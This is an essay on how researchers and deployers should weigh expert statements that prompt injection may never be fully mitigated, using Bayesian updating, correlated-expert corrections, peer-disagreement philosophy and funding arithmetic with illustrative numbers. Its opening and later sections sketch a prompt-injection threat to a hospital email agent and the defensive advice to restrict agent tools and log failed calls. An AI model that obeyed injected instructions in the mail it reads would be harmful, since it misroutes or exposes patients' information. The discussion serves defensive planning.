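A hospital could use Jacob and colleagues' design to sort its mail. A reader model would assign each message a department from a fixed list and an urgency from 1 to 5, and the model in charge would file it. A stranger could probably get a message marked urgent when it wasn't, or sent to the wrong department. As long as the agent had no tool for sending email or opening patient records, the stranger couldn't use it to steal those records. The agent also couldn't answer the mail, so a hospital that wanted replies written and sent automatically would have to accept more risk or keep a person in the loop.

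## How to update on a consensus statement

Suppose an alignment researcher, whose job is to get AI systems to do what people intend, reads that a closed gathering has agreed that prompt injection is unfixable. The researcher already had an opinion and must decide how far to move it. That decision breaks down into five steps:

1. Choose one reading of "unfixable" and turn it into a definite claim.
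2. Estimate how likely the claim was before the statement appeared.
3. Estimate how likely the group was to issue the statement if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.
4. If several groups have issued similar statements, allow for what they have in common.
5. Examine the arguments directly.

The first four steps take a few minutes. The fifth may take weeks, and it can make the third and fourth almost irrelevant.

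### Fixing the reading

David C ended the NCSC post by saying there was a good chance that prompt injection would "never be properly mitigated in the same way" as SQL injection. That claim is about one kind of remedy, a clean separation of instructions from data. The headline of TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* (2025) left out "in the same way", so it seems to cover every remedy, including the limits on an agent's powers that David C recommends in the same post. A researcher who relied on the headline would be estimating the probability of something David C hadn't claimed.

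People also disagree about what counts as a fix. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", rejects the argument that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) argues that parameterised queries protect a database completely against SQL injection. If a programmer applies them wrongly, correcting the mistake restores full protection. By that standard, a model that resists 99 percent of attacks is still unfixed. Someone who accepts 99 percent could call the problem nearly solved based on the same test results, so the researcher needs to choose a standard before estimating anything.

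### Setting a prior

The prior is the probability the researcher gives the claim before considering the consensus statement. The researcher can base it on how similar security problems turned out and on how language models work. There are too few comparable cases to justify a precise figure, so it is better to try several priors and see whether the choice changes the conclusion.

Researchers should write down their prior before reading the statement, because people find it hard to remember afterwards what they used to think. They should also note which evidence the prior is based on. If it already reflects the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a panel that relies on the same 12 has less to add.

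Probabilities for different deadlines must be consistent. If nobody ever fixes a problem, then nobody fixes it by 2030, so a researcher who gives 60 percent to "never" must give at least 60 percent to "not by 2030".

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form it is

P(U | S) / P(F | S) = [P(U) / P(F)] × [P(S | U) / P(S | F)]

U means the problem is unfixable on the chosen reading, F means it is fixable, S means the group issues its statement, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after the statement, the first bracket is the odds before it, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

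As an illustration, suppose the prior probability that the problem is unfixable is 50 percent, or odds of 1. Suppose also that a panel like this one would call the problem unfixable 80 percent of the time if it were, and 50 percent of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the new odds are 1.6 and the new probability is 1.6/2.6, or 62 percent.

A rise from 50 to 62 percent may seem small for a consensus of experts. It is small because of the assumed 50 percent chance that the panel would issue the same statement even if the problem were solvable. To judge whether that assumption is reasonable, we can imagine 100 such panels meeting today in a world where engineers will find a good fix in 2035. Today's defences still fail in that world, and the panellists have read the same papers, so many of the panels would issue the same statement. The more of them that would,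 the weaker the statement is as evidence about 2035.

A panel might instead say that a particular defence is broken because its members have broken it. It might say so 95 percent of the time if the defence is broken and 2 percent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 47.5, which raises a prior of 50 percent to about 98 percent.

The probabilities in the ratio are for *issuing* the statement, not believing it. A panel whose members privately doubt the claim may still sign it as a useful warning, and a panel that firmly believes it may publish nothing. Readers also rarely hear about panels that met and couldn't agree. Suppose ten independent panels discuss the question, and five call the problem unfixable while five say nothing. With the same inputs, each statement multiplies the odds by 1.6, and each silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The odds fall to about 0.11 and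 the probability to 10 percent, whereas a reader who knew only about the five statements would have raised the probability. It falls because these panels would be expected to issue about eight statements if the problem were unfixable and five if it weren't.

### Five statements

Suppose five panels have all issued the statement and no others met. If the panels are independent, the researcher multiplies the odds by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, which gives a probability of 91 percent.

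Before counting five warnings, the researcher should check that they are separate. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* attributes David C's post to the agency's research team, while TechRadar names David C. Someone who read the two articles a week apart might remember two warnings. A reporter would cover the post whether or not it was correct, so the coverage has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the researcher's estimate.

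Even separate panels may share members, papers and methods. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of experts turns five into 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Using that as the exponent gives odds of 1.6^1.67, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 69 percent. The four extra statements then raise the estimate by 7 percentage points, instead of the 29 they would add if the errors were independent.

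The exponent is only a rule of thumb, since the formula wasn't designed for yes-or-no verdicts. One way to check it is to model the dependence directly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all five panels take their verdict from one shared source, and a 50 percent chance that each judges separately, which also produces a correlation of 0.5. Then the chance that all five say "unfixable" is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.56 if it is unfixable

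0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.27 if it is fixable

The ratio is 2.1 and the probability is 68 percent, so the rule of thumb works well here. It works less well when each statement is strong evidence. Every row of the table assumes a prior of 50 percent and an 80 percent chance that experts would make the statement if the problem is unfixable.

| Chance of the statement if the problem is fixable | Likelihood ratio | After one statement | After five, if independent | After five, correlation 0.5 (rule of thumb) |
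|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 89% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 99% | 84% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 91% | 69% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 53% | 66% | 56% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the top row, the shared-source model gives 92 percent instead of 97. In the bottom row, panels would say "unfixable" equally often whether or not the problem can be fixed, so the researcher's estimate stays the same however many panels say it.

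The prior matters as well. If two careful people hear the same five correlated statements, one could go from 20 percent to 35 and the other from 80 percent to 90 without either making an arithmetic mistake. Changing the correlation to 0.2 raises the middle row's 69 percent to 79, and changing it to 0.8 lowers it to 64. If the two people compared their inputs, they would at least find out that they disagree mainly about the prior.

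### When the argument replaces the authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that somebody who fully understands an expert's argument has little left to learn from the expert's reputation. In his example, a sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time while the sprinkler is running. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is night doesn't change it, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

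Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for experts. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to produce belief among experts. An outsider who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from those that the claim is probably true. Once the outsider has the arguments, the experts' belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

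A researcher who has updated on a panel's statement, and then reads the panel's argument and finds it convincing, shouldn't multiply by a second full likelihood ratio, because the statement was evidence mainly that such an argument existed. The researcher should go back to the prior, update on the argument, and then, taking the argument as given, multiply by how many times more likely the panel was to issue the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. If the panel had nothing else to go on, that ratio is 1.

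Suppose the panel relied on the theorem by Bhatt and colleagues about filters that rewrite prompts, and the researcher sees that the theorem doesn't cover filters that refuse prompts. Then the theorem gives no support to a claim about all defences, regardless of how distinguished the panel is.

Yudkowsky's equation holds only if the reader has the whole argument and can judge it. The essay gives two reasons why readers seldom do. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against the argument, which the reader can't discover by studying the evidence the authority used. Judging the strength of a step may also take intuition from thirty years of experience. Someone who has attacked language models for years may sense that a new defence resembles one that failed in 2024 without being able to explain why. That kind of knowledge is more useful for judging claims about current defences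 than claims about the designs of 2040.

Sometimes nobody has written down the counterarguments yet. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that people in the early or mid-2000s had no good reason to be very confident that AI would improve in a sudden leap, because the case for it had significant gaps. Years later, writers published arguments for slower progress that made some readers much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have understood every argument in print and still not known some of the most important ones.

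The reader may also misjudge a proof. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises the proof as sound. The mathematician then shows it to colleagues, who check it independently and all wrongly say it is unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician should still become less confident, because a sound proof and a subtly flawed one can feel the same to the person checking them.

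Some made-up numbers show how this applies to impossibility proofs. A researcher gives even odds that a proof is sound, then reads it and finds what looks like an error. Such researchers catch the error in 90 percent of flawed proofs but also mistakenly see one in 20 percent of sound proofs. The chance that the proof is sound falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent. The researcher then learns that three specialists have checked the proof and approved it. Specialists approve 95 percent of sound proofs and 30 percent of flawed ones. If the three worked independently, the chance that the proof is sound rises to 88 percent. If two of them trusted the third instead of checking for themselves, it rises only to 41 percent, so the error is still probably real.

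The best response to such a conflict is usually to show someone the error. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, recommends this for anyone who thinks they know something the experts have missed, because experts who hear the point should change their minds if it is as strong as it seems. Lewis also describes Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a doubter and a defender of the experts bet on how a specialist will react to the objection, with the loser paying the specialist's fee. For a flaw in a proof, the fee would often be less than the value of a month spent wondering who is right.

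### When the disagreement remains

Sometimes the researcher reads everything, talks to the panel and still disagrees. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the problem is unfixable, while five panellists each say 90 percent. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, where a peer is roughly someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the subject "a mere infant" compared with many others it covers, and no position has won general acceptance.

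Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), he imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one friend is 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After enough races, that friend should conclude that they are by far the better judge of the two, even though the only evidence is that the two disagreed. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that the friend was wrong to be 70 percent confident.

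Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar view using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. If the second friend had said $450, more than the entire bill, the first could safely ignore it, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hadn't done that. Christensen's general rule is to work out who probably made the mistake without using the reasoning in dispute. For example, the first friend could take into account that the second was up all night, but couldn't argue that the second must be wrong because the answer is $43.

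Under that rule, a researcher can object that the panel spent a day on the problem and that nobody in the room had ever designed a processor. Saying the panel is wrong because instructions can be separated from data would break the rule, since that is the question in dispute.

Gregory Lewis goes further, arguing that in most cases your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's, and for much less if the others are experts. If the five panellists are only the researcher's peers, a simple average is (30 + 5 × 90)/6, or 80 percent. If they count as 1.67 people because their errors are correlated, and the researcher's errors are unrelated to theirs, the weighted average is 67.5 percent.

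Lewis's best point here is the question "How are you better?" A researcher can easily find reasons to distrust a panel, such as that its members know each other, that they earn their living from attacks, or that the organiser chose the question. But the researcher may have the same biases and less knowledge. Evidence that the experts are unreliable doesn't make the researcher any more reliable, and if nobody can forecast security research 20 years ahead, the researcher can't either. It is therefore sensible to move the probability closer to the prior and hold it with less confidence, rather than return to a favourite theory.

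Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against modesty of this kind. Dreamers often believe they are awake, but someone who is awake needn't assign a one-in-three chance to being asleep, because waking people have evidence that dreamers lack. Similarly, someone with a specific, checkable objection has no reason to ignore it just because cranks also think the experts are wrong. But in the last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky rejects both modesty and immodesty as rules, because people who use either to correct a real fault tend to overcorrect. He also distinguishes a field that is doing badly from one in which a given outsider could do better. For example, security research might neglect new architectures because attacks are quicker to publish, but a newcomer might still be unable to design one.

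Lewis replies to this sort of argument by asking for results. In Lewis's experience, people known for being right against the consensus are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Lewis gives no data for this, and Yudkowsky could answer that people who defer to consensus haven't shown better results either.

Kelly's total-evidence view seems to fit the case of prompt injection best. On this view, the reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and the opinions of peers, in proportions that vary. A genuine proof can justify dismissing a colleague's doubts, but a large number of independent peers can outweigh almost any argument. Kelly stresses that the number of peers who agree means little unless they formed their opinions independently, and borrows an example from G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a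 distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Students who simply adopted their teachers' view add no more evidence than the followers of Goldman's guru.

### Averaging or multiplying

On the equal-weight view, the researcher should average opinions, whereas the calculation using Bayes' rule multiplied the evidence from five panels. Either method can be right, depending on whether the people involved have the same evidence.

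Lewis quotes an example by the programmer Hal Finney in which averaging fails completely. Someone flips two coins out of sight, and both land heads. You see one coin and I see the other, and we each report a probability of one half that both are heads. The average is still one half, but we can now both be certain, because either of us would have said zero after seeing a tail. We learn more from the two reports together than from either alone because they came from different evidence.

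If two forecasters study identical weather data and both say 70 percent, the second forecast mostly confirms that the first forecaster didn't make a mistake, so a reader's estimate should stay close to 70 percent. Experts on prompt injection are much like these forecasters when they discuss published attacks. Their agreement should count for more when they have tested different private systems, because each expert then adds separate evidence. A panel could help its readers by saying which kind of evidence its members relied on.

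Elga describes another adjustment, for an adviser who lacks something you know. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of rain, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should consider what the forecaster would say if they knew about the seeding, rather than adopt the 5 percent or ignore it. Consensus statements need this adjustment as they age. A panel that met in late 2025, for example, hadn't seen the training results that Chen and colleagues published in 2026. The researcher should try to estimate what that panel would say today, or ask a few of its members.

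Experts can also make their opinions easier to combine by reporting what they think before they adjust for other people's opinions. Lewis suggests that people keep two figures, their credence "by my lights" and their credence all things considered, and usually publish the first. In Lewis's example, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice and Charlie are each 40 percent sure. Beatrice hears Adam's view and announces 60 percent, while Charlie announces 40. An outsider who averages the three announcements gets 60 percent, rather than the 53 percent that their own views average to, because Adam's view has been counted one and a half times.

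One reader of Lewis's essay reported, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an unpublished simulation of what happens when people don't do this. A crowd guesses a cow's weight one at a time, and each guess is

guess = D × (average of the guesses so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

where D is how much people defer. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The formula shows why. If D is 0.9 and the first person simply reports what they see, that one observation still makes up about 66 percent of the crowd's average after 100 guesses. With no deference it would make up 1 percent. Each person may be improving their own guess by deferring, while making the crowd's average less useful to everyone who comes later.

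### Acting while unsure

A hospital choosing an email agent needs to know whether an adequate fix for prompt injection will arrive during the contract, not whether the problem is unfixable forever. Suppose that restricting the agent would cost £50,000 in lost convenience over three years. Without restrictions, attacks would cost £500,000 if no fix arrives in that time and nothing if one arrives immediately. Restrictions are then worth their price if the chance of no fix in that time is above 10 percent.

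The probability of "not within three years" can't be lower than the probability of "never". So the hospital should restrict the agent whether the researcher's figure for "never" is 91 percent, 69 percent or even 20 percent. Correcting for dependence doesn't change this decision. A deployer should plan for the weakness to persist, whether or not the experts are right about the distant future.

In practice this means assuming that an injection will eventually succeed. David C tells designers to assume it could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also recommends detailed logs. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

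### Paying for a search

A funder faces a different calculation. If a fix would be worth 100 in some unit and a project to find one costs 5, the project is worth funding when

100 × p > 5

where p is the probability that it succeeds. Anything above 5 percent is enough, so a funder can think that a fix probably doesn't exist and still pay somebody to look for it.

The probability p is the chance that a fix exists multiplied by the chance that this project finds it if it exists. Suppose the second chance is 50 percent, which is generous. A funder who treats the five panels as independent would estimate a 9 percent chance that a fix exists, so p is about 4.4 percent and the project just misses the threshold. Correcting for dependence, which made no difference to the hospital, raises the chance that a fix exists to 31 percent and p to about 16 percent, so the project is easily worth funding.

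The 5 percent threshold applies only if the money would otherwise do nothing. If the funder could spend the same 5 on better restrictions for agents and get benefits worth 15, the search would need a 15 percent chance of success to be an equally good use of the money. The funder should also value the fix at less than 100 if another laboratory would soon have found it anyway. If the project's cost falls to 1, though, a 1 percent chance of success is enough to break even.

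Individual researchers can reason the same way about their careers. Lewis argues that someone can work on an idea they think is probably a dead end, because a field where many people do so has a good chance of finding a better path. Suppose a fix exists and 20 teams try unrelated approaches, each with a 2 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 33 percent. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who pursues unorthodox theories as a "worker ant" for the profession but says that anyone made dictator should follow the consensus. An alignment researcher could spend a decade trying to separate instructions from data inside a model while advising every hospital to assume the attempt will fail.

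### Pessimism that fulfils itself

If experts say that a problem is unfixable, researchers and funders may move on to other things, and then nobody finds the fix. This can make a prediction that the problem will still be unsolved by a certain date come true, and it can distort the evidence that later readers use, though it can't change whether a fix is mathematically impossible.

Suppose a fix exists and the current researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding it each year, or 40 percent over ten years. If a pessimistic consensus drives away half of them and halves the yearly chance, the ten-year chance falls to 22 percent. Ten years without a fix will then make the pessimists look more convincing, but it favours "unfixable" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.29, compared with 1.67 if all the researchers had stayed. Anyone who cites a decade of failure should therefore check how many people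 were still looking for a fix.

The usual historical example is *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks couldn't compute certain functions. They also suspected, without proof, that networks with more layers would be a dead end, and they were wrong. Work on neural networks declined in the 1970s and revived in the 1980s, when researchers showed how to train networks with several layers. People still argue about how much the book contributed to the decline, because computers were also slow and other approaches to AI looked more promising.

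A pessimistic statement might also attract researchers. A claim on the architecture reading, that no fix exists for models built as they are now, gives an ambitious researcher a reason to build them differently. And some people take up a problem because others have called it impossible. To start finding out whether statements about prompt injection have attracted researchers or driven them away, someone could count papers and grants before and after the best-known ones.

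Pursuing an impossible fix also does harm. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle, trisecting an angle, doubling a cube or building a perpetual motion machine. It had wasted much time on them, and some of the inventors had ruined themselves. Nobody had yet proved that the three geometrical problems were impossible with ruler and compass. The proofs came in 1837 and 1882, and the Academy had been right on all three. If it had waited for them, it would have kept reviewing mistaken constructions for another century.

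In security, unlike in geometry, the search for a solution can do harm. A company that expects a fix next year may give its agents more access this year, even when the researchers are honest about their chances. That is a reason to keep the hospital's decision separate from the funder's, but it isn't a strong reason to stop looking.

Funders can also waste less by paying in stages. Suppose the project costing 5 begins with a trial costing 1, in which outside attackers who know the design try to break it. If 80 percent of projects fail the trial and stop there, the expected cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. A 1.8 percent chance of success is then enough to justify starting, provided the trial never rejects an idea that would have worked.
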